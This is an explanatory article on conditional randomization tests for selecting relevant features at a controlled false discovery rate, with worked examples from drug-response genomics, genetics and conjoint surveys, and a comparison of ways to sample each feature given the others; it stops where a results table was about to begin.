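# Conditional randomization tests for selecting the features that matter, with false discovery rate control

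## What it means for a feature to matter, and how errors are counted

A conditional randomization test (CRT) tests whether one input variable provides information about an outcome that the other input variables lack. The analyst replaces the variable with random draws from its distribution given the others and checks whether a number computed from the data, often a model's prediction error, changes. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test as a way to get a p-value for each of many variables without modeling how the outcome depends on them. Analysts usually run it on every variable and pass the p-values to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which uses them to select variables at a target rate of false discoveries. Many applications are in biology and medicine, where one experiment can measure thousands of variables on a few hundred samples.

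A *feature*, which statisticians also call a covariate, is an input variable, and the *response* is the outcome. A data set has n samples, each with values for m features, X_1 to X_m, and a response Y. The symbol X_-j stands for all the features except X_j.

### A drug, a model and a ranked list

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, reworked a typical case. Biologists had tested anti-cancer drugs on hundreds of cancer cell lines and had recorded gene mutations and gene expression levels for each line. They wanted to know which of these genomic features go with the response to a given drug. For one drug, PLX4720, Tansey and colleagues followed the original analysis as closely as they could. They dropped features with little correlation with the response, fitted an elastic net (a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets many of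 them to zero) and ranked the features by the size of their coefficients. At this point the usual practice is to report the top of the ranking as discoveries. Tansey and colleagues instead computed a p-value for each of the 873 features that had more than a negligible coefficient. A few of the results:

| Rank by coefficient | Feature | Coefficient size | p-value | Selected at a 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
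| 1 | BRAF V600E mutation | 0.0975 | at most 0.00001 | yes |
| 3 | RP6-149D17.1 | 0.0665 | 0.2108 | no |
| 4 | RNU6-104P | 0.0652 | 0.9970 | no |
| 10 | HIP1 mutation | 0.0519 | at most 0.00001 | yes |
| 672 | NTSR1 mutation | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | yes |

Five of the ten features with the largest coefficients made the final list, along with 33 lower-ranked features. Nobody knows which features truly matter for the response, so we can't tell from this case which list is better. The p-values also come from a cross-validated version of the test that Tansey and colleagues treat as an approximation. Still, a scientist who had followed up those ten features would have spent half the effort on ones with little evidence from the test.

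### The null hypothesis

For feature j, the CRT is a test of the hypothesis

H_0: Y is independent of X_j given X_-j.

Candès and colleagues call a feature X_j *null* if, once all the other features are known, learning X_j would not change the distribution of the response, including its average and spread. They call any other feature relevant. In a linear or logistic regression, a feature is null exactly when its true coefficient is zero, as long as no feature is a perfect function of the others. The definition does not assume a regression model, so it also covers responses that depend on the features in complicated ways.

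The condition about perfect functions matters for gene data. If two columns record the same gene without error, each is null given the other, however much the gene matters. Near-copies are relevant in principle but hard to detect. In a linear model, leaving out X_j raises the mean squared error by the square of its coefficient times the variance X_j still has once the other features are known. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives this formula. For a feature with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with one other feature, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. At a correlation of 0.99 it is about 0.02, so leaving out the feature raises the error by about a fiftieth as much as it would if the feature were uncorrelated with the other and had the same coefficient.

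A feature X_j can have a *marginal association* with Y, meaning the two are related when all other features are ignored, and still be conditionally independent of Y given those features. Suppose two genes have standardized expression levels X_1 and X_2 with a correlation of 0.6, and only the first drives the response: Y = βX_1 plus noise. If the features are Gaussian (bell-shaped), someone who knows only X_2 will predict X_1 as 0.6X_2 and Y as 0.6βX_2. The second gene is therefore associated with the response, and any reasonable marginal test will detect this with enough samples. But X_2 adds no information about Y once X_1 is known, so the second gene is null.

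Marginal tests can also miss features that matter. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair coin flips, and let Y equal 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each flip alone is independent of Y, but together they determine it, so a conditional test can find both.

The right notion depends on the purpose. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which is a marginal question. Whether the best possible prediction requires a particular biomarker is a conditional question, and a biomarker can be strongly associated with the disease without being necessary for that prediction.

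Geneticists have a stronger defence of marginal testing. Correlated genetic variants tend to sit close together on the genome, so a null variant flagged by a marginal test still helps locate a relevant one nearby. Candès and colleagues accept that this is useful, but object that the reported error rate can be thoroughly misleading if each discovery is treated as a region of the genome while the error rate still counts single variants.

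### Counting errors

A *p-value* is a number computed from the data. For a null feature, the p-value is less than or equal to any given level a with probability at most a. Rejecting the null hypothesis for a null feature is a *type I error*. An analyst who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore makes this error with probability at most 5% for each null feature. *Power* is the share of the relevant features that the procedure selects.

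Controlling the type I error for each feature does not guarantee a low proportion of false discoveries among the selected features. Suppose that 40 of the 873 genomic features were relevant and 833 were null, and the analyst selected every feature with a p-value of at most 0.05. With a power of 80%, the list would contain about 32 relevant features and 42 null ones (5% of 833), so more than half of the discoveries would be false.

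The quantity that describes the list is the *false discovery proportion*:

FDP = (number of null features selected) / (number of features selected),

with the value 0 when the list is empty. If a procedure selects 20 features and 3 of them are null, the proportion is 3/20 = 0.15. In a real study the scientist sees the 20 but cannot tell which 3 are null, or that there are 3. What a procedure can control is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected value of this proportion over repetitions of the whole study. The analyst chooses a target level q, and the procedure should keep the FDR at or below it. Tansey and colleagues used q = 0.2 in the drug study.

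The FDR is an average, so the proportion of false discoveries can vary widely between studies. An FDR of 0.1 could mean that ten studies each have one false discovery in ten, or that nine studies select nothing and the tenth makes only false selections. Candès and colleagues warn that the second pattern can occur when p-values are strongly correlated. The proportion is then zero most of the time, but when the procedure does select something, the proportion can be far above the target.

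A stricter standard is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of selecting even one null feature. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, recommend it for confirmatory work, where avoiding any false positive takes priority, and consider FDR control often sufficient for exploration. A scientist choosing genes for follow-up experiments can usually tolerate a known fraction of false positives, and controlling the family-wise error rate would reduce power too much.

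### Importance scores have no error rate

Most machine learning software scores the importance of each feature, and scientists often rank features by these scores. In a regression, the score is typically the size of the coefficient. In a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, it is usually the amount by which splits on the feature reduce the mixing of different outcomes within the branches, as *Machine learning approaches for biomarker discovery using single-cell RNA sequencing* explains. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the gain from adding a feature to each possible subset of the other features. Popular tools such as SHAP build on them.

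None of these scores comes with the distribution it would have for a null feature. A coefficient of 0.065 may be large or trivial depending on the penalty, the sample size and the correlations among the features. A scientist who keeps the top ten features will keep ten even if every feature is null. A test supplies the missing distribution by generating values of the statistic under the null hypothesis.

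Attempts to attach significance levels directly to the scores have a mixed record. The inventors of the random forest proposed a "z-score" for each variable, which Candès and colleagues note has no theoretical justification. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, derive exact p-values for the features with the highest Shapley-based scores, accounting for the fact that those features were chosen using the data. Their method requires strong conditions, including Gaussian noise of known variance. It also tests a different hypothesis, which concerns a feature's contribution relative to the other selected features and ignores the ones left out.

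Some scores are positive for null features even with unlimited data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on 10,000 samples with two Gaussian features correlated at 0.6, only one of which entered the formula for the response. The Shapley-based score gave importance to both. The two-gene example above shows why. X_1 alone explains β² of the variance of Y, X_2 alone explains 0.6²β² = 0.36β², and both together explain β². The Shapley value of X_2 is the average of the variance it adds when it comes first, 0.36β², and the variance it adds when X_1 is already there, which is zero. X_2 therefore gets 0.18β², or 18% of the total importance, even though it is null.

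Rankings can also be unstable. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, the ranks of molecules by SHAP score varied significantly between training runs, and even the best-ranked ones sometimes fell to the middle of the list. A few that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally ranked near the top, so a scientist who trained the model only once could have reported them as findings.

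Scores do give some indication of how much a feature contributes, which a p-value does not. In a large data set, even a tiny effect can have a tiny p-value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore argue for combining the two. As a minimum requirement, they propose that an importance measure be zero exactly when the feature is null. Some common measures meet this requirement, at least in theory, including the loss in accuracy when one retrains the model without the feature. But the requirement applies to the ideal quantity, and an estimate from finite data still needs a test.

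### The world and the model

People often confuse whether a feature is informative about the response, given the other features, with whether a particular trained model uses it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance separately for each case. A feature X_j is irrelevant to the response Y if the two are conditionally independent given the other features. It is irrelevant to a prediction function f if changing x_j never changes f(x), a definition that involves neither the response nor the distribution of the data.

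The answers can differ in both directions. Tansey and colleagues point out that a poorly trained model may rely on a null feature, and a correct explanation of that model would then flag the feature as important. Ewald and colleagues construct the opposite case, a response whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The best possible model for squared error ignores the second feature, even though that feature carries information about the response.

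Whether to ask which features a model responds to or which ones determine the outcome depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model responds to, whether or not the model is any good, with a cancer biologist, who uses a model to learn which genes determine the response to a drug. They compared two versions of Shapley values, one that follows the model's formula and one that follows the correlations in the data. When simulated loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features, their predicted risk of default fell much more with the first version's ranking. For the biologist's case, the team simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes in real expression data from leukaemia patients, and the second version found more of the 40 genes at each position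 in the ranking.

The gene result, which seems to contradict the complaint that Shapley values reward null features, depends on the model. Chen and colleagues had fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading credit across the group brought back relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. This helps a biologist who will work down a ranking, but it doesn't limit the share of null genes in the list.

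The CRT and most of the methods built on it test whether a feature is related to the response in the world, given the other features. They use the trained model as a tool, and a bad model reduces power without making the p-values invalid. A smaller group of methods tests what a trained model uses for a given prediction. Neither kind of test establishes causation by itself, because a relevant feature may, for instance, share an unmeasured common cause with the response.

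### The model-X assumption

Every test of conditional independence needs some assumption, because no method can be valid for all possible distributions and still have useful power. Classical regression makes assumptions about the response, for example that it is linear in the features with Gaussian noise. The *model-X assumption* is that the joint distribution of the features is known, while the response may depend on them in any way. The joint distribution determines the *conditional distribution* of each feature given the others, X_j | X_-j, which makes it possible to compute p-values that are valid for any n and any m. Candès and colleagues describe this change in assumptions as shifting "the burden of knowledge". It works well when the experimenter controls the features, as in gene knockout experiments, or when many samples exist with features but no response. In *Empirically Calibrated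 Conditional Independence Tests*, Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey (2026) point to large public databases of tumours and cell lines as a source of such samples. They also warn that with many features and few samples, the estimated conditional distributions are often inaccurate, and model-X methods then often fail to keep the type I error at its stated level.

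## Computing a valid p-value for one feature

Under the model-X assumption, a computer can draw from the conditional distribution of X_j any number of times. Candès and colleagues use these draws to see what values a statistic, such as the size of a lasso coefficient, takes when the feature is null.

### The algorithm

In the steps below, X_j is the column of all n values of feature j, and a *resample* is a redrawn copy of that column.

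1. Choose a test statistic T(X_j, X_-j, Y) that tends to be larger when the feature matters, such as the absolute value of its lasso coefficient. Compute it on the real data and call the result t.
2. For each of the n samples, draw a new value of feature j from its conditional distribution, given that sample's other features. Do not use the response. The n new values form one resample.
3. Put the resample in place of the real column, leave everything else unchanged, and compute the statistic again.
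4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B resampled statistics.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of resampled statistics at least as large as t) / (B + 1).

If B = 99 and four resampled statistics are at least as large as t, the p-value is 5/100 = 0.05. With a lasso coefficient as the statistic, step 3 requires a new lasso fit for each resample, which becomes slow when there are many features.

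### Why the p-value is valid

If feature j is null, Y carries no information about X_j beyond what X_-j provides, so the real column X_j follows the conditional distribution X_j | X_-j even when Y is also held fixed. The computer draws each of the B resamples from this same distribution without using Y. Given X_-j and Y, the real column and the resamples are therefore B + 1 independent draws from one distribution.

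Such draws are *exchangeable*, which means that putting them in a different order does not change their joint distribution. The analyst applies the same function T, with the same X_-j and Y, to every column, so the B + 1 statistics are exchangeable too. Now rank them from largest to smallest. If there are no ties, the rank of t is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to B + 1. This rank is the number of resampled statistics that are at least as large as t, plus one for t itself, so the p-value is the rank divided by B + 1. For a null feature, then,

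P(p ≤ a) = ⌊a(B + 1)⌋ / (B + 1) ≤ a,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With B = 99 and a = 0.05 the probability is exactly 5/100. The bound holds for every possible value of X_-j and Y, so it also holds on average over them. The argument never uses the size of n or m, or the way in which the response depends on the features.

### The added 1, ties and losses

The 1 in the numerator counts the real column, which is one of the B + 1 exchangeable columns. Many analysts leave it out and divide the count by B, which seems a natural estimate of a tail probability but usually raises the type I error, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. For a null feature, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so the probability that the count divided by B is at most a is (⌊aB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 20 and a = 0.05, this is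 2/21, or about 9.5%.

The mistake matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero and would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

With B resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 resamples, and the p-values of at most 0.00001 in the drug study took at least 99,999. The test is still valid with a small B, but the p-value is noisy. If 5% of all possible resamples would match or beat the real column, runs with B = 999 will mostly give p-values between 0.036 and 0.064.

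Ties raise the p-value, because the formula counts resampled statistics equal to t. This keeps the test valid but can make it conservative. Ties are common with the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the real column gets a zero, every resampled absolute coefficient is at least as large, so the p-value is 1. If a null feature gets a nonzero coefficient in only 3% of draws, the test at the 5% level rejects about 3% of the time. Li and Candès (2022), in *Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems*, break ties at random, which makes the rank uniform again. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, note that a similar rule for permutation tests makes the outcome less reproducible.

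If the statistic is a loss, such as a model's prediction error, a small value is evidence that the feature matters, so the comparison has to be reversed. Tansey and colleagues count the resamples whose loss is less than or equal to the observed loss. If all 99 resamples give a higher loss than the real column, the correct p-value is 0.01, but the formula for large values gives 1. An analyst who forgets to reverse the comparison may not notice, because null features would still get valid p-values and the error rate would look fine, even though the test had lost nearly all its power.

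### Why shuffling the column fails

The older way to create a null column is to shuffle the feature's values across samples. Shuffling preserves the feature's distribution and breaks its connection with the response, but it also breaks its connection with the other features.

Suppose two features X_1 and X_2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The response Y is X_2 plus standard normal noise, so X_1 is null. The statistic T is the sum of X_1Y over n = 100 samples. X_1Y has a mean of 0.9, so T should be near 90. Suppose T is 93, and the sums of X_2Y and Y² equal their expected values, 100 and 200.

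A shuffled X_1 has no relation to Y, so the products average zero. Each product has a variance of 1 × 2 = 2, so the sum of 100 products has a standard deviation of √200 ≈ 14. The observed 93 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

The CRT instead draws X_1 from its distribution given X_2, which is normal with mean 0.9X_2 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The resampled sums have mean 0.9 × 100 = 90 and variance 0.19 × 200 = 38, so their standard deviation is about 6. The observed sum, 93, is about half a standard deviation above the mean.

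| How the analyst makes the null columns | Mean of the resampled sums | Standard deviation | p-value with B = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling X_1 | 0 | 14 | 0.001 |
| Drawing X_1 given X_2 | 90 | 6 | about 0.31 |

More data makes the false alarm worse, because the observed sum grows in proportion to n while the standard deviation of the shuffled sums grows only in proportion to √n. Shuffling is an exact test of a different hypothesis, that X_1 is independent of the pair (X_2, Y). That hypothesis is false here, so the rejection is correct, but it doesn't show that X_1 helps predict Y once X_2 is known.

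The CRT can detect X_1 when it matters, but the high correlation makes this hard. If the response were X_1 + X_2 plus noise, the observed sum would on average be 19 above the mean of the resampled sums, whose standard deviation would be about 9.5. This simple statistic would therefore be only about two standard deviations above the mean, even though X_1 would have as large a coefficient as X_2.

The same problem affects *permutation importance*, a popular score for how much a trained model's error rises when one column is shuffled. Suppose a model for the original response predicts 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2. Its mean squared error is 1.008, close to the best possible value of 1. Shuffling X_1 raises the error to 1.08, while redrawing X_1 given X_2 leaves the expected error at 1.008. A larger test set only makes the estimate of this 0.072 gap more precise. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment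 through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, for linear models in general, the permutation importance of a null but correlated feature does not vanish as the test set grows, which leads to false positives. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains what happens with more flexible models. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling one creates combinations that hardly ever occur, so the model has to make predictions where it had no training data nearby.

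Shuffling can work if the analyst restricts it. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard remedy when the other features take few values, which is to group the samples by those values and shuffle X_j within each group. With continuous features, or with many features, almost every sample has its own combination of values, so shuffling within groups changes almost nothing. Grouping similar samples into bins is only an approximation, because X_j can still depend on the other features inside a bin.

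Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, found that unrestricted shuffling can also give valid p-values in large samples for some statistics, though not for the plain sum of X_1 times Y. In one of their tests, the analyst regresses X_1 and Y separately on X_2, multiplies the two sets of residuals and adds up the products. In the example above, this sum has a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the analyst shuffles X_1 and repeats its regression, the mean is still about zero but the standard deviation is about 10. Ai and Niu divide each sum by its own estimated standard deviation, which makes both approximately standard normal and therefore comparable. The regressions must be accurate enough for this to work, and the p-values are guaranteed to be valid in finite samples only if the feature is independent of the response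 and the other features together.

### What validity requires

The proof requires the true conditional distribution. If the analyst has to estimate it, the guarantee is no longer exact, as Zhang, Chen and Leng (2026) emphasize in *CRT*. The proof also requires independent samples, because step 2 draws each value separately. There are also two conditions on how the analyst runs the test.

The resampled copies of the feature must be drawn without using the response Y. If an analyst discards copies that happen to be strongly associated with Y, thinking that a null column shouldn't be, the remaining copies are less associated with Y than chance would produce, and the p-values come out too small. A simulator that takes Y as an input causes a different problem. If it is accurate, its draws reproduce the real feature's association with Y, so the test rejects relevant features no more often than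 null ones.

The statistic must also treat the real and redrawn columns alike. Berrett and colleagues require the analyst to choose it in advance, or at least without looking at the column under test. The analyst may look at Y and X_-j, for example to decide which kind of model to fit. The statistic can include fitting the model, as long as the analyst repeats the fit for every resample.

Fitting a model once, with the real column, and then comparing errors on the same samples breaks the symmetry. The fitted coefficient for X_1 has adapted to chance patterns in the real column that the resamples lack. For least squares on the two-feature example, a short calculation shows that with large n the resulting p-value is half the usual two-sided regression p-value. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the null feature about 10% of the time. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), an analyst who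 uses a single fitted model must evaluate it on data independent of the training set, which means splitting the samples and losing some power.

A bad model of the response can reduce the power of the conditional randomization test, but the p-value remains valid. Tansey and colleagues note that this holds even if an adversary chooses the model. Classical p-values, by contrast, can be invalid even when the model is correct. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 500 samples and 200 features, in settings where the logistic model was correct. When the response was a fair coin flip unrelated to any feature, the standard p-value for a null feature was at or below 0.05 in 16.9% of data sets. When 20 other features affected the response, the figure was 19.2%, and p-values at or below 0.001 occurred more than 20 times as often as they should have.

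### Randomization tests and propensity scores

The CRT descends from a test that R. A. Fisher described in 1935 for randomized experiments. Rosenbaum (1982) explains its logic in *Conditional Permutation Tests and the Propensity Score in Observational Studies*. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, each person would have had the same response under any other assignment. The experimenter can therefore hold the responses fixed and compute how often the other possible assignments would give a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one. This works because the experimenter knows the probability of each assignment. In the CRT, the feature replaces the treatment, and its conditional distribution replaces the randomization.

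In an observational study, researchers don't know the assignment probabilities. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the *propensity score* as the probability of receiving a treatment given a person's measured characteristics. For a feature with two values, the propensity score gives the conditional distribution that the CRT needs.

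Rosenbaum used it to extend Fisher's test. He assumed that the propensity score follows a logistic model with unknown coefficients, and compared the real assignment only with those that give the same totals of the measured characteristics among treated units. These assignments are all equally likely, whatever the coefficients are. His example has ten artificial units, five with a characteristic equal to 1 and five with it equal to 0. The response is five times the characteristic, plus 1 for treated units. One unit in each group is treated, so the treated responses add up to 7. Of the 45 ways to choose two units out of ten, 11 give a total of at least 7, so Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.24. Ten of these 11 pairs consist of two units with the characteristic, which have high responses even without treatment. Only 25 pairs take one unit from each group, and only the real pair reaches 7,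 so the p-value drops to 0.04. Ignoring the characteristic hides a real effect here, whereas ignoring the other feature in the two-feature example created a false one.

Rosenbaum's exact method needs characteristics with few distinct values, because otherwise no other assignment has the same totals. Candès and colleagues avoid this restriction by assuming the conditional distribution is known, which allows continuous features and any number of them. They also distinguish the CRT from a 1983 method by Freedman and Lane, which fits a linear model of Y without X_j and shuffles its residuals. That method is exact only if the estimated residuals match the true ones, so it depends on a good model of Y.

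The name has caused some confusion because researchers had already used "conditional randomization test" for experiments in which the analyst restricts the comparison to certain assignments, such as those with a similar balance between groups. In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) would reserve "randomization test" for cases where someone physically randomized the variable, and they call the CRT a quasi-randomization test.

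They show why the distinction matters with a trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend health services one at a time, in random order. Reshuffling only this order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in patients' length of stay. Reshuffling the months of admission, which nobody had randomized, gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the same statistic. The second test assumes that patients admitted in different months are interchangeable, which is doubtful if some illnesses are seasonal. A CRT on observational data likewise relies on a model of the conditional distribution, which the analyst has to defend.

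## Obtaining the distribution of each feature given the others

How well an analyst can defend the distribution of a feature given the others depends on where that distribution comes from. In some studies, an experimenter chose it or biology determines it. In most, the analyst either assumes a family of distributions and estimates its parameters, or trains a machine learning model to sample from it.

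### Distributions set by an experiment or by inheritance

In a *conjoint experiment*, survey respondents choose between two imaginary profiles whose attributes a computer picked at random. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) applies the CRT to a survey about immigration to the United States. Each of 1,396 respondents compared five pairs of hypothetical immigrants, described by nine attributes such as country of origin, education and profession. The computer picked most attributes independently, with every value equally likely, so the analyst can redraw one of them by repeating the random choice.

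Two rules linked some of the attributes. An immigrant escaping persecution could come only from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia, and a high-skill job such as doctor required at least two years of college. So when the analyst redraws the country of an immigrant escaping persecution, the new country must be one of those three. Otherwise, the draw could produce someone fleeing persecution in France, a profile that no respondent saw.

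The survey's randomization rules determine this distribution, so the analyst needs no data to learn it. The test also allows one person's five answers to depend on one another, because the proof requires independence only in the random choice of profiles. The draws take almost no computing time, but the statistic, a regression with interactions between attributes, took about six minutes on 50 processor cores for each p-value with B = 2,000. The original analysis of the survey averaged over the other attributes and found little evidence of a penalty for Mexican immigrants, but Ham and colleagues found that respondents distinguished between Mexican and European immigrants.

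Human reproduction runs a similar experiment. A child inherits one strand of each chromosome from each parent, and that strand is a patchwork of the parent's own two strands. Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies*, use a standard model of this copying. It starts on either parental strand with probability 1/2. Between two neighbouring sites at genetic distance d, it stays on the same strand with probability

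(1 + e^(−2d)) / 2.

Geneticists have measured these distances. A stretch of a million DNA letters typically has d = 0.01, which gives a probability of 0.99 of staying and about 0.01 of ending up on the other strand.

To test a region of the genome, the analyst holds fixed the parents' strands and the child's DNA outside the region, and draws a new version of the region from the copying model. Bates and colleagues call this version a digital twin. If the child's DNA comes from the same parental strand at both ends of the region, the twin is almost always identical to the child and adds no evidence. If the copying switched strands inside the region, the twin usually switches somewhere else. In a data set of 100,000 children with both parents, only about 2,000 of the 200,000 inherited strands switch within a given region of a million letters. The distribution is known, but the effective sample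 is small, and the method can locate an effect only to within a fairly wide region. In one simulation, the team divided 591,513 sites into 532 regions of about five million letters each.

The method needs genetic data from at least one parent, and software must infer which variants sit on the same strand. In a simulation, the results were the same with inferred strands as with the true ones. The design also supports causal conclusions, which a CRT usually does not. Ancestry, diet and upbringing do not affect which parental strand a child inherits, so they can't explain an association that remains when the parents' DNA is held fixed.

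### Gaussian and hidden Markov models

If the features have a joint Gaussian distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, every conditional distribution is Gaussian too, with

mean = μ_j + Σ_j,-j (Σ_-j,-j)⁻¹ (x_-j − μ_-j)

variance = Σ_jj − Σ_j,-j (Σ_-j,-j)⁻¹ Σ_-j,j.

Here Σ_j,-j is the row of covariances between feature j and the other features, Σ_-j,j is the same numbers as a column, and Σ_-j,-j is the covariance matrix of the others. The mean is the prediction from a linear regression of X_j on the other features, and the variance is the part of X_j's variance that the regression leaves unexplained.

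Suppose three features each have mean 0 and variance 1. X_1 has a correlation of 0.7 with X_2 and 0.5 with X_3, and X_2 and X_3 have a correlation of 0.5. Given X_2 and X_3, the formula gives X_1 a mean of 0.6X_2 + 0.2X_3 and a variance of 0.48, so the standard deviation is about 0.69. For a sample with X_2 = 1.5 and X_3 = −1, the mean is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The computer draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by 0.69 and adds 0.7. It does the same for the other samples, each with its own mean.

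Inverting Σ once gives the regression weights and conditional variances for all m features, so the analyst does not need to run a separate regression for each. The conditional variance of feature j is 1 divided by the jth diagonal entry of the inverse. The regression weights are the other entries in row j, divided by the diagonal entry, with their signs reversed. For 1,000 features, a laptop can do the inversion in a moment, but estimating Σ is hard because it has about 500,000 distinct entries. With fewer samples than features, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the analyst has to add assumptions or get more samples.

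A Gaussian distribution describes genotypes poorly, which count the copies (0, 1 or 2) of a variant that a person has at a site. Nearby sites are strongly related, because people inherit DNA in blocks and a population has a limited variety of common blocks. A *hidden Markov model* represents this dependence with a hidden state at each site, representing the common pattern that the person's DNA follows there. The state may change from one site to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state has its own probabilities for the genotypes.

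To redraw site j, the computer calculates the probability of each hidden state there from the genotypes on both sides. It then draws a state with those probabilities and draws a genotype from that state's distribution. One pass along the chromosome in each direction gives the quantities needed for every site, so the work grows in proportion to n times m. *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models* (Sesia, Sabatti and Candès, 2017) reports the same scaling for knockoffs, a related method that makes one synthetic copy of all the features together.

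Sesia and colleagues argue that geneticists know the distribution of genotypes unusually well, from both theory and data. Programs such as fastPHASE already fit hidden Markov models to fill in missing genotypes. A simulation in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) used fastPHASE to estimate a model with 20 hidden states for 100 sites on chromosome 1 from the genotypes of 1,011 people. Much larger datasets exist, such as the UK Biobank, which has 500,000 people.

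### Learned samplers

When no such structure is available, the analyst can train a model to predict the whole distribution of X_j from the other features. Tansey and colleagues used a *mixture density network*, a neural network that takes a sample's other features and outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several bell curves (five in their case). To draw a value of X_j, the computer picks one curve with probability equal to its weight and draws from that curve. Each feature needs its own network.

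Tansey and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 500 samples and 500 features, and a target FDR of 10%. Shuffling the columns gave an FDR of nearly 80%. A single network per feature came much closer but still missed the target. The features were jointly Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, so the correct conditional was a single Gaussian whose mean is the sum of the other 499 features divided by 500. The network could represent this, but it had many parameters that the problem didn't need, and 500 samples were too few to estimate them well. They then trained 100 networks per feature, or 50,000 per data set, and used the spread among them to make the p-values more conservative, which brought the FDR close to the target.

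In the drug study, the networks received 100 principal components (weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible) instead of the raw features, for numerical stability. This changes the test somewhat, because the 100 sums may not preserve a near-copy of the feature under test, and the draws will then be less tightly tied to the near-copy than they should be.

Boosted trees take less computation. *Black Box FDR* (Tansey, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used them to predict each feature from the others, in a method for studies that run many experiments in parallel. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the trees output the probability of a 1, and a draw is a coin flip with that probability. For a continuous feature, trees that predict only the average are not enough, because a draw also requires the spread around it. The simulations had 50 features and split the data into three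 parts, which required 150 tree models, and each p-value used 200 draws. Sample sizes ran from 100 to 50,000. The FDR exceeded its 10% target when samples were few and the estimated conditionals were poor, but stayed within the target with more samples. The paper's cancer data had 294 cell lines for one drug and 528 for the other, near the bottom of the simulated range.

*Diffusion models*, the technique behind many image generators, can represent almost any shape of distribution. During training, the computer adds random noise to real values of X_j, and the network learns to estimate how to remove the noise, given the noisy value and the other features. To draw a value, the computer starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, with the sample's other features as a fixed input. Each draw therefore takes many runs of the network, and each feature still needs its own model.

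Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, avoid the separate models by training one network on the joint distribution of all the features. They use *flow matching*, which trains the network to move points from random noise to realistic data. To draw X_j, they start with noise in every position. At each step the network predicts the final point, then they overwrite the known features with their real values and mix in a smaller amount of fresh noise. After 15 to 50 steps they keep only position j.

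The overwriting introduces an error. Zhao and colleagues show that without a correction, the draws approach a distribution whose density is proportional to the square of the correct one. For a Gaussian conditional, this halves the variance, so the resamples would vary too little. Zhao and colleagues change the formula in the later steps to remove this bias.

A pretrained model needs no training on the analyst's data. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network already trained on a large number of synthetic tables. The analyst supplies rows with known values of X_j as examples, and TabPFN returns a predicted distribution of X_j for new rows in a single pass. For a continuous feature, Salem draws a value by picking one of 200 quantiles of this distribution at random, so no draw can fall outside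 the most extreme quantiles. For a categorical feature, Salem draws a category according to the predicted probabilities.

The costs differ most in how they grow with m and B:

| Sampler | Models to train for m features | Model runs for B draws of one value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | m | 1 |
| Boosted trees | m for each part of the data | 1 |
| Diffusion model | m | B times the number of steps |
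| Flow matching | 1 | 15B to 50B |
| TabPFN | none | 1 |

With 500 samples, 500 features and B = 1,000, flow matching needs between 3.75 and 12.5 billion network runs, while the mixture density networks need 250,000. Many of these runs can happen in parallel. Training one model helps most when the analyst needs many different conditionals, as Zhao and colleagues do when searching for causal graphs, where the set of known features changes from test to test.

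### A test of TabPFN as the sampler

Salem used TabPFN both to predict the response and to draw the features. In each run, 80% of the rows were examples for the two models and 20% were test rows. The statistic was the average log-probability that the first model gave to the true responses. Each p-value used B = 1,000 draws, and the test level was 0.05. Salem did five runs on each of 11 synthetic data sets. The column of null tests below gives the number of null features times five.

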